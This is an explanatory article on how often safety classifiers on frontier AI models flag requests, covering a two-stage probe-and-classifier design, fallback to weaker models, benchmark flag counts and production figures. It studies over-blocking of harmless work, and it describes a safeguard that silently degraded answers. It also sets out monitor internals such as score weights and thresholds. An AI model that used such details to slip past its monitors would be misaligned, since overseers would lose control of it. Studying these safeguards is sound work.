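# How often safety classifiers flag requests to frontier AI models: what system cards report and what it says about ordinary use

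## What a safety classifier does and what happens when it flags a request

A safety classifier is an automated system that runs alongside a large language model, screens users' requests and the model's answers, and can stop an exchange that falls into a category the developer has chosen to block. Developers put classifiers on their most capable ("frontier") models mainly because a good answer in a few subjects, such as biology, chemistry and computer security, could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. But vaccine researchers also ask about viruses, and people who defend company networks ask how intruders get in, so a classifier that stops dangerous requests will tend to stop some harmless ones too.

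A classifier flags a request or exchange when it decides that it belongs to a blocked category. The flag rate is the share of all requests, or of all working sessions, that are flagged. Developers report some flag rates in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe tests of its capability and safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also published a research paper and documentation for programmers that together describe in fair detail how its classifiers flag requests.

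### Flags and model refusals

A request may go unanswered because the model refused it or because a safety classifier flagged it. A model refusal involves no classifier, since developers train the model itself to turn down certain requests. A classifier is a separate system that can stop the model partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists refusal training and classifiers among the company's defences, along with after-the-fact analysis of how people use the models.

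Because the classifier is separate from the model, a developer can change it after the model's release, and the flag rate then changes too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later after a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with a newly trained cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a flag rate for Fable 5 needs to include the date it was measured.

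The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse in the logs. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, point out that both reach the customer's software with "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. A separate field names the category of the classifier that stepped in, so a count of refusals that ignores this field may mix the two kinds. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's current documentation, the field is blank when a refusal fits no named category. Inspect, the testing software maintained by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates models, labels a classifier's decline "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

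### The two-stage design

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, describes how the company screens for harmful computer-security work. A probe, which is a detector that uses little compute, checks all traffic. Anything it flags goes to a second classifier, a trained language model, and the two together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic modelled this on an earlier system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that earlier system in detail.

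A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Normally these serve to produce the next token and then go to waste. The probe reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

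p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations at the current token, W for the learned weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They also smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens (16 at a time in training), so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged.

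The second stage costs more and sees more. It is an "exchange classifier": it assesses the prompt first and then the answer in the context of that prompt, batch by batch, while the model is still writing. This is why a flag can arrive before the user has seen a word or halfway down the page. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second stage was an adapted copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its score did not simply overrule the probe's. The system combined the two raw scores:

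final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a score of 2, which is suspicious, and the classifier gives −4, which is reassuring, the weighted result is −0.7. Whether that counts as a flag depends on the threshold the developer has set. These weights are from the Sonnet 4.5 system, and a cyber classifier on a later model may well use different ones.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they have no visible effect on the user. The probe can only pass an exchange to the second stage, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same work, compares to escalating a request to a manager. In a month-long trial on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had blocked everything it passed on, more than a hundred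 times as many queries would have gone unanswered. Using two stages also saves money because the expensive classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier single exchange classifier.

The second stage can't correct the probe's misses, because it checks only the exchanges that the probe flags. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly everything dangerous. In an earlier two-stage version, which used a small language model instead of the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from their own attack tests, and about 10% of traffic then went to the second stage. They note that OpenAI also uses two tiers, although its first tier is a topic filter, which for biology determines only whether the content is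 about biology.

Setting the final threshold is as much a policy decision as an engineering one. Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the screened categories

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 went on general sale with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch it was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. The difference between what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 users can get is therefore largely due to the classifiers. When it announced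 the models, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without any fallback, which is when a flagged request is handed to a less capable model.

The new classifiers on Fable 5 cover four areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** The blocks are aimed at offensive work such as building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and malware. They take in dual-use work on purpose, meaning work that can serve both attack and defence.
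- **Biology and chemistry.** At launch most requests in these fields triggered a fallback. After an update on 6 August 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, speaks of a large fraction of dual-use queries in areas such as virology, toxicology and drug design, and still advises professional biologists against relying on the model.
- **Distillation.** This is the use of one model's output to train a competing model. The classifiers look for attempts to extract Fable 5's abilities, including its reasoning.
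- **Frontier model development.** A narrow set of tasks falls here, among them distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's stated worry is that it would speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards.

These came on top of an older and narrower classifier for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic already ran on its recent frontier models.

The list differs between models, even within one company. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities so that customers can secure their own programs, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled software, where attackers do it more often. Opus 5 has no biology fallback. Its successor, Opus 5.5, has one because it is more capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

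Material other than the user's message can trigger a classifier. Anthropic explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory. A harmless question about a folder of documents can be flagged because of what one of the documents contains.

### What the user sees

A flag's effect depends on how the person reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. At launch that model was Opus 4.8; by October 2026, biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 5 and offensive-security requests went to Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose another model.

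By default, Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to the model, does not automatically pass a flagged request to another model. The request ends, and the reply reports a refusal and, where one applies, its category. The API returns this reply as a successful response, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it. Customers can write code to try another model, or opt in to server-side fallback, in which Anthropic's servers retry the request within the same call. They can accept Anthropic's recommended substitute or name up to three of their own. Anthropic recommends no substitute for requests flagged as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and advises changing the prompt instead.

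A third group falls between the apps and the API, and Anthropic describes it only as "some Claude interfaces". Fallback is automatic on these interfaces, and the customer cannot configure it.

### What gets counted

An API call is one request to the model. An exchange is a request and its answer. A trial is one complete attempt at one benchmark task, and a session is one user's continuous stretch of work or conversation. In a simple chat, these units are similar in size. They differ more when the model works as an agent, because it carries out a long task by itself in many steps, each a separate call.

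If a company gives an agent ten programming tasks of 200 calls each, and a classifier flags one call, the flag rate is 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) by call but 1 in 10 (10%) by task. Published rates can also use different units. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, while the 0.05% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is a share of queries. Those two figures also cover different models and different sets of blocked topics, so the ratio between them isn't useful.

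Fallback can also make the number of flags understate how much of the work the weaker model did. After a conversation on the API falls back to a substitute model, Anthropic's servers generally send its later fallback-enabled requests straight to that model for about an hour, and these produce no new flags. Without fallback, the count can instead be too high, because software that resends a blocked request to the same model usually gets another refusal, and one offending passage may produce several flags. Bricken and colleagues explain that when several agents share a session, only the agent that was flagged moves to the weaker model. A "flagged session" may therefore have run mostly on the model the customer asked for.

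### Right and wrong flags

A flag rate does not show how many flags were correct. To work that out, someone has to know whether each flagged request was one the classifier was meant to catch. The counts below, for 10,000 requests, are invented.

| | In the blocked category | Harmless | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

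The flag rate is 189 in 10,000, or 1.9%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of blocked-category requests that it flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. More than half of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it flags only 1% of harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common than blocked-category ones.

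If half of the 10,000 requests belonged to the blocked category, the same classifier would flag 4,500 of those and 50 of the harmless ones. The change in mix alone would raise precision to 99% and the flag rate to 45.5%.

Writers do not always distinguish the flag rate from the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's plain-language account gives the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false positive rate. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the flag rate, but it can be much lower if many of the flags were correct.

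The table also classes every request as either harmless or in the blocked category, but dual-use work is often both. A security worker who writes an exploit to prove that her own company's software needs repair is doing something harmless, yet Fable 5's cyber classifier is meant to block exploit writing. If 60 of the table's 90 correct flags fell on people like her, precision by category would still be 48%, but only 30 of the 189 flags, or 16%, would have stopped someone dangerous.

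## How system cards count flags on benchmarks

Flag counts in system cards are a by-product of capability testing. Developers measure a model's capabilities by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods. If safety classifiers are on during a test, they may stop some attempts or pass them to a weaker model, whose results then count toward the final score. Anthropic reports how often the classifiers intervened on a handful of benchmarks, usually in a sentence or two beside the score, but its way of counting varies between benchmarks.

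The counts below come from Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 (June 2026), Opus 5 (July) and Fable 5.1 (September). A turn is one step in an agent's work, usually a single call.

| Benchmark | Model | Trials | Trials with a flag | Calls or turns affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5 | 445 | 20.9% | not given |
| FrontierBench v0.1 | Fable 5 | not given | 26% | 42% |
| FrontierBench v0.1 | Opus 5 | 370 | 4% | 5% |
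| FrontierBench v0.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | none | none |
| ProgramBench, several agents | Fable 5.1 | not given | 72% | under 1% |
| Toolathlon Verified | Fable 5.1 | 324 | 4.6% | not given |

### FrontierBench v0.1

FrontierBench v0.1 is a set of 74 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, typing commands and reading the output. It comes from the team that made Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier benchmark of the same kind. The new tasks are harder and include more science and engineering: computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs, and performance work on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Fable 5's classifiers screen biology, so this mix was likely to trigger them.

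Anthropic ran the benchmark with mini-SWE-agent, a harness (software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results). Opus 5 attempted each task five times, for 370 trials in total. Its classifiers flagged and refused 5% of API calls, in 4% of trials (about 15). Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls, in 26% of trials. When a call to either model was flagged, Opus 4.8 took over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never set off a classifier, so Anthropic did not give it a fallback model. The flag counts do not cover the scores in the card's summary table, which come from separate runs by Harbor, an outside organisation.

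Anthropic gives the number of attempts per task only for Opus 5, which made five. If Fable 5 did the same, its 26% is about 96 trials. The two Claude models ran at different reasoning settings. Fable 5 used "max", the highest, while Opus 5's headline result used "xhigh", the next one down. More reasoning can make trials longer, which gives the classifiers more chances to flag something. That might explain a little of the difference between 26% and 4%, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of six.

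The classifiers' scope explains the difference better, since Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biology fallback and its wide safety margin in cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi, in his review of the system card, *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that Anthropic also improved the classifiers themselves but could not give Fable the improvements because of issues with the White House. Some improvements had reached the Fable line by 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with safeguards that it says produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1 also lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does.

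GPT-5.6 Sol worked through the same 74 tasks in the same harness, behind OpenAI's safeguards, without a flag. Fable 5's 26% therefore reflects what Anthropic chose to flag as well as what the tasks contain. The comparison doesn't show which company made the better choice. OpenAI's classifiers may be better at telling research from weapons work, or they may simply block less.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench

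Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 coding tasks. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of each of those trials. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each attempted every task five times, for 445 trials. Fable 5 evidently did the same, since 20.9% matches 93 out of 445 and no other whole number of trials. At five attempts per task, those 93 trials must have involved at least 19 tasks, and possibly many more if the classifiers flagged some tasks on only some attempts.

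The figures of 20.9% in June and 26% in July come from different tasks and possibly different classifiers, so the increase does not establish a trend. The Terminal-Bench figure comes from the June launch, before Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier on 1 July. The FrontierBench figure appeared on 24 July without a date for the runs.

Anthropic gave no separate ProgramBench results for Fable 5 in June, saying that its cyber classifiers block requests to reconstruct compiled programs. Each of the benchmark's 200 tasks gives the agent a compiled program (the machine-readable file without its source code) and the program's documentation. The agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way, without internet access or decompiling tools. Anthropic dropped 34 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests, and it reported results for Mythos 5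 and Opus 4.8 on the other 166.

The gap in the results is a sign of how far the block extended. ProgramBench's tasks include rebuilding SQLite, a database, and FFmpeg, a video tool, which is demanding but ordinary programming. A benchmark that isn't meant to test security can still fall into a category that Anthropic blocks because of attackers.

By September Anthropic was publishing ProgramBench scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It gave no flag count for the single-agent runs, so readers can't tell how much of the work a fallback model did. It did give a flag count for a version of the test in which several agents share the task, discussed below.

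### Calls against trials

In Fable 5's FrontierBench results, the classifiers flagged 42% of calls but only 26% of trials. One would expect the share of trials to be higher, because each trial contains many calls and counts as flagged if any of them is flagged.

If 42% is a share of all calls, the flagged trials must have been much longer than the others. Let f be the share of trials with at least one flag and c the share of all calls that the classifiers flagged. Let r be the average number of calls in a flagged trial divided by the average number in an unflagged one. Flagged calls can occur only in flagged trials, so c is at its largest when the classifiers flag every call in them. Measuring everything in units of one average unflagged trial, the flagged trials then contribute f·r flagged calls out of a total of f·r + (1 − f):

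c ≤ f·r / (f·r + 1 − f)

Solving for r gives the minimum length ratio:

r ≥ c(1 − f) / (f(1 − c))

For Fable 5, the flagged trials must have had at least (0.42 × 0.74) / (0.26 × 0.58) = 2.06 times as many calls as the others on average. For Opus 5, the minimum ratio is (0.05 × 0.96) / (0.04 × 0.95) = 1.26.

The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, which matters more for Opus 5 than for Fable 5. Fable 5's minimum could be anywhere from about 1.97 to 2.16, and Opus 5's anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6. Opus 5's could be as low as 1.0 because its 5% and 4% might both have been 4.5% before rounding, so its figures don't show that flagged trials were longer.

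A ratio of two is plausible. A longer trial gives a classifier more chances to flag something. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a flag, 18% of 20-call trials would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 100-call trials. The weaker fallback model may also need more steps to finish, and the tasks that trigger the classifiers may just be longer.

But 2.06 assumes that the classifiers flagged every call in the flagged trials, including those before anything suspicious had happened. If they flagged a share s of the calls in those trials, the required ratio is

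r = c(1 − f) / (f(s − c))

If 75% of the calls in a flagged trial are flagged (s = 75%), Fable 5's flagged trials would have to be 3.6 times as long as the rest. If s is 50%, they would have to be 15 times as long, which is hard to believe. Yet s can't exceed 50% under one natural way of counting, where the harness sends each request to Fable 5, resends any refused request to Opus 4.8, and counts both calls, because each flagged call is then matched by an unflagged one.

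After a flag, fallback inside Anthropic's servers generally keeps the conversation on the substitute model for a while, so an agent might make dozens of calls but be flagged only once or twice. For flagged calls to reach 42% of all calls, Anthropic would have to count as flagged every call that Opus 4.8 answered.

Anthropic's phrase "flagged 42% API calls on 26% of trials" could also mean that the classifiers flagged 42% of the calls within the 26% of trials that had a flag. This reading doesn't require unusual trial lengths. The two readings give very different totals, as the following illustration shows for 100 trials with invented lengths.

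| | 42% of all calls | 42% of calls within flagged trials |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in each of 74 unflagged trials | 50 | 50 |
| Calls in each of 26 flagged trials | 103 | 50 |
| Flagged calls | 2,678 | 546 |
| All calls | 6,378 | 5,000 |
| Flagged share of all calls | 42% | 11% |

For Opus 5, with trials of equal length, the second reading would bring the share of all calls down from 5% to 0.2%.

The wording slightly supports the first reading, especially for Opus 5, where Anthropic writes of "5% of the API calls, in 4% of the total trials". However, the first reading requires the classifiers to have flagged nearly every call in the flagged trials, or those trials to have been extremely long, so the arithmetic supports the second, though neither point is conclusive. The trial figures, 26% and 4%, are safer to quote because they mean the same thing on both readings.

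### The counts for Fable 5.1

The September card contains the most striking gap between two units of counting, episodes and turns. For the multi-agent version of ProgramBench, Anthropic compared a single agent, a team of five equal agents, and a lead agent that could start any number of helpers. With the classifiers on and Opus 5 as the fallback model, Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes but under 1% of all turns.

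Both figures describe the same runs, and quoting either alone would be misleading. Together they imply that the average episode had more than 72 turns, because 72 in every 100 episodes contained at least one affected turn and affected turns were under 1% of the total.

The figures also suggest a different fallback rule from the one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Opus 4.8 handled the rest of a trial after a flag. If one flag had moved an agent to the weaker model for good, far more than 1% of turns would have been affected, unless nearly all the flags came at the very end. It is more likely that the fallback model handled a turn or two and Fable 5.1 then resumed. The choice of rule greatly changes the number of affected calls but doesn't change the number of trials with at least one flag.

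In June, Anthropic left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench because the classifiers blocked the benchmark's core task, so it is a little surprising that they let more than 99% of turns through three months later. Anthropic had retrained the classifiers in the meantime, though it still blocks the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The new classifiers may be better at distinguishing between rebuilding a program and attacking it. Or perhaps the June classifiers would also have let most turns through, and Anthropic left Fable 5 out because of its blocking policy. There is no published Fable 5 count that would show which explanation is right.

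Toolathlon Verified is closer to office work. Its 108 tasks cover office productivity, online shops, data analysis and web research, and the agent works in apps filled with realistic data. Fable 5.1 attempted each task three times, for a total of 324 trials, with its safety classifiers on and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In 11 trials (3.4%), a safety refusal led Opus 4.8 to do part or all of the work. The classifiers ended four more trials, which Anthropic scored as failures. Anthropic's 3.4% figure excludes those four. Including them, the classifiers intervened in 15 trials (4.6%).

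These trials averaged 23.7 turns, for a total of about 7,700. If each of the 15 affected trials had a single flagged turn, 0.2% of turns would have been flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many turns were actually flagged.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the benchmark most like FrontierBench, with 66 tasks in much the same fields, from computational biology to GPU performance. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on it 990 times and reported a score about five points lower than Mythos 5.1's. It did not publish the share of trials that fell back, so there is no new figure to compare with the 26%. The counts above also don't cover Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists as a September release (Anthropic, 2026).

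### What the counts leave out

None of these counts is broken down by the category of classifier that fired. FrontierBench tasks might touch at least three of the four areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover. A computational biology task could trigger the biology classifier, work on GPU performance might trigger the one for frontier model development, and almost any command-line task can involve steps that resemble an intrusion. Anthropic's API returns the category with each refusal, so a breakdown would take little extra work. Without one, readers can't tell whether the 26% comes from a few biology tasks or from false alarms spread across the other tasks.

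The counts have no error bars, and the number of trials makes them look more precise than they are, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If a task asks the agent to analyse a virus genome, a classifier that flags the first of five attempts will probably flag the others.

Assuming 370 trials, the uncertainty in Fable 5's 26% flag rate on FrontierBench depends on how independent the five attempts at each task are. If all the trials were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.26 × 0.74 / 370, or 2.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from about 21.5% to 30.5%. If the five attempts at a task always had the same outcome, there would be only 74 independent observations, and the standard error would be 5.1 points and the interval 16% to 36%. The actual uncertainty is presumably between these two. Opus 5's 4% is about 15 trials, which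 could come from as few as three tasks if the classifiers flagged every attempt at them.

Benchmark scores give direct evidence of this kind of clustering. Fable 5.1's card includes results on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which has 70 tasks from scientific research. Anthropic found that on two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded in either at least 80% or at most 20% of its attempts. As a result, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points, roughly double that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the numbers of trials were similar. Flags may well cluster at least as much as these success rates, because a flag depends on what a task is about, which stays the same from one attempt to the next.

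The gap between Fable 5's 26% and Opus 5's 4% is unlikely to be due to chance, even under the pessimistic calculation. Fable 5's 26% on FrontierBench and 20.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are close enough that the difference could be chance even if every trial were independent.

Another omission concerns retries and the calls that follow a fallback. Suppose an agent needs 40 calls to finish a task, and a classifier flags the tenth because of a passage that stays in the conversation from then on. Depending on the set-up, the log could show any of these:

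- **One flag in 40 calls (2.5%).** The servers move the conversation to the weaker model and don't screen for Fable 5 again.
- **31 flags in 40 calls (78%).** Every later call goes to Fable 5 first, the classifier flags it again, and the server answers with the weaker model inside the same call.
- **31 flags in 71 calls (44%).** The same thing happens, but the harness makes a separate call to the weaker model each time.

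In all three cases the weaker model does the same 31 steps, and the count by trial is one. Anthropic doesn't state which of these set-ups produced the 42% and the 5%.

A flag doesn't always lead to a fallback. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which the agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a score of zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. It did the same for Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows. Anthropic says safeguard interventions probably lowered the two models' results, but doesn't report how many there were.

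A count of refusals can also miss a safeguard that works without refusing. Anthropic says, for example, that its original safeguard against helping rival developers train models modified the model's capabilities while it was running, and that it later replaced this safeguard with a block that forwards requests to a less capable model. Under the original design, a user could have received a worse answer with no refusal to log. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the launch and contrasted it with the biology and cybersecurity filters, which notify users when triggered.

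### Tests with the safeguards off

Anthropic runs many of its tests without some or all of the classifiers, most consistently in the subjects where the classifiers would flag requests most often. It does this because testers need to see what a model can do when nothing blocks it to judge how dangerous it could be.

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. It says it left out Fable 5.1 because that model's classifiers "consistently fire across all tested cyber capability evaluations", making its performance nearly identical to that of the fallback model, Opus 4.8. This amounts to a flag rate near 100% on those tests, though Anthropic gives no number. The same card's life-sciences results, on protein design, laboratory protocols and genetic data, are also for Mythos 5.1.

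System cards don't handle safeguards consistently on general benchmarks. On Toolathlon Verified, Fable 5.1 had its classifiers on, while the older models it was compared with had theirs off. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 ran on the public API with safeguards, while Mythos 5 ran on an internal API without them. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic notes that Fable 5's scores reflect its production safeguards and fallback to Opus 4.8, but for Humanity's Last Exam, BioMysteryBench and several other benchmarks it lists a score only for Mythos 5. According to a footnote in the Opus 5 card, one number in the Fable 5 column, for a benchmark of medical questions, is from Mythos 5.

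Some classifiers may have been on even when a model is called "Mythos". Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. In part of its behavioural audit, where one AI model probes another for bad conduct, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier on except the cyber ones. In the same audit, it ran Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers on and fallback to other models, over about 720 investigations. Anthropic reports that behaviour worsened slightly when a less well-behaved model took over, but not how often this happened.

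Anthropic publishes flag rates for only a few benchmarks. It leaves out the cybersecurity tests, where the rate would be close to 100%. It also gives no counts for many tests where Fable ran with its safeguards on, such as SWE-bench Pro, which consists of ordinary software repairs. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so flags probably made little difference. The benchmarks with published rates fall between these extremes, and an average of their rates would not describe benchmarks in general, let alone ordinary use.

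### Recall and policy scores

System cards more often report whether safeguards catch harmful requests than how often they flag requests overall. Anthropic reports both. For Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, it reports recall, the share of a set of harmful examples that was flagged, testing each model with the safeguards it runs with. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers saturated this test, meaning they flagged essentially everything they were meant to.

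A classifier with high recall can have almost any flag rate. One that flagged every request would have perfect recall, and so would one that flagged only the harmful ones. Recall therefore can't replace a count like the 26% on FrontierBench, and it doesn't measure how often harmless work is flagged. To measure that, Anthropic separately tests how often its classifiers block defensive security work.

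OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes a different type of score. In *GPT 5.5*, his review of the card, thezvi complains that its measures for mental health and self-harm record only whether the model violated OpenAI's policy, not whether the answer helped the user. He also objects that OpenAI doesn't say exactly what it is measuring on another test, where GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% and its predecessor 99.8%.

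A policy-violation score and a flag rate can change independently. If a system declines to answer a harmless question about depression, the refusal violates no policy and does not hurt the score, but it would count as a flag if a classifier caused it. A developer could therefore improve its policy-violation score by blocking more requests, without publishing anything that showed how many harmless ones it blocked.

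This makes it hard to compare companies from their cards alone. The FrontierBench result for GPT-5.6 Sol is useful because Anthropic ran OpenAI's model on the same tasks as its own and reported its flags too. But Anthropic could see only what OpenAI's system returned, so it would have missed a safeguard that changed an answer without notice. There is less evidence about Google's models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic took Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from the public leaderboard and had no run of its own in which to count flags.

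## The case that benchmark rates overstate the burden on ordinary users

Most people ask AI models for help with letters, spreadsheets, homework and everyday code, not with designing proteins or reconstructing compiled programs. A classifier aimed at weapons and computer break-ins should rarely intervene on their requests, however often it does so on a benchmark. On this view, the rate that matters is the one on production traffic, the requests that users send to a deployed model. Anthropic took this position when it launched Fable 5. It conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests, but said that the great majority of sessions never triggered them.

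Benchmarks are a poor guide to ordinary use partly because the people who build them look for tasks that current models find hard, which often leads them to research science and specialised programming. They also usually give every task the same weight. FrontierBench has 74 tasks, so one computational biology task makes up 1.4% of the total whether one user in a hundred does that kind of work or one in a million.

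The argument rests mainly on four production figures, all from Anthropic.

| Figure | What the classifiers covered | Traffic | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.38 percentage points | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, published 2025 | Conversation |
| 0.05% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | Query |
| Under 5% | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | "Early data" on Fable 5, June 2026 | Session |
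| About 0.03% | Frontier model development | Estimate for Fable 5, June 2026 | Share of traffic |

### The same classifiers on exams and in conversations

The most direct evidence for this argument comes from running the same classifiers on both benchmark questions and real conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the method Anthropic later refined. They trained the classifiers to block only information about chemical weapons.

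The classifiers flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. On a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations. The GPQA rate therefore greatly overstates how often the classifiers stop ordinary conversations.

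GPQA and MMLU both ask about chemistry, yet the classifiers flagged the GPQA questions 17 times as often. A question's difficulty therefore seems to matter as well as its subject, and benchmark authors choose difficult questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to recognise it as harmless. Among classifiers that resisted attacks equally well, the larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes. If that trend continues, some of the excess flagging on hard benchmarks will disappear as classifiers improve.

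The same paper also tested chemistry questions from ordinary users. It used 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, after a Claude model had picked out the conversations about chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of these queries by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That 3.4% is about nine times the rise on general Claude.ai traffic, although the two samples come from different services. It is still far below the 26% on GPQA, and it suggests that the classifiers let through most of what ordinary users ask about chemistry.

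### How Anthropic measured the 0.38-point rise

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users and compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. The sample didn't include companies that use the model through the API, where long automated tasks are more common.

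When Anthropic announced the paper in February 2025, it said the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant. It had calculated a separate 95% interval for each of the two refusal rates. With separate intervals, a rise that small does not count as significant if the model alone refuses more than about 1% of conversations.

The paper's significance test is weak if both versions handled the same 5,000 conversations, as its description suggests. A classifier can stop an answer but can't make the model answer something it has refused, so the classifiers would have caused all 19 extra refusals. Treating 19 as a random count gives a 95% interval for the rise of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. The effect was small, but "not statistically significant" doesn't mean here that there may have been none.

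The rate was low partly because the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to keep it low. They tried many combinations and picked the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 points to the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and no more than 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

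The same research programme produced very different rates on Claude.ai traffic when its priorities differed. An earlier prototype, built to put resistance to attack above almost everything else, refused about 44% of this traffic. This was higher than the 26% of FrontierBench trials in which Fable 5's classifiers intervened, even though the traffic came from ordinary users. An improved version, with rules covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. These figures weaken the general form of the argument, because ordinary users' mostly harmless questions keep the flag rate low only if the developer has also tuned the classifier not to flag them.

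The gap between 1.74% and 0.38% also suggests that wider coverage raises the rate. The two systems used the same methods, but the one with broader rules had a rate about four and a half times as high. Fable 5's classifiers cover far more than either, since they screen most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. The 0.38-point rise therefore can't be used to estimate Fable 5's rate.

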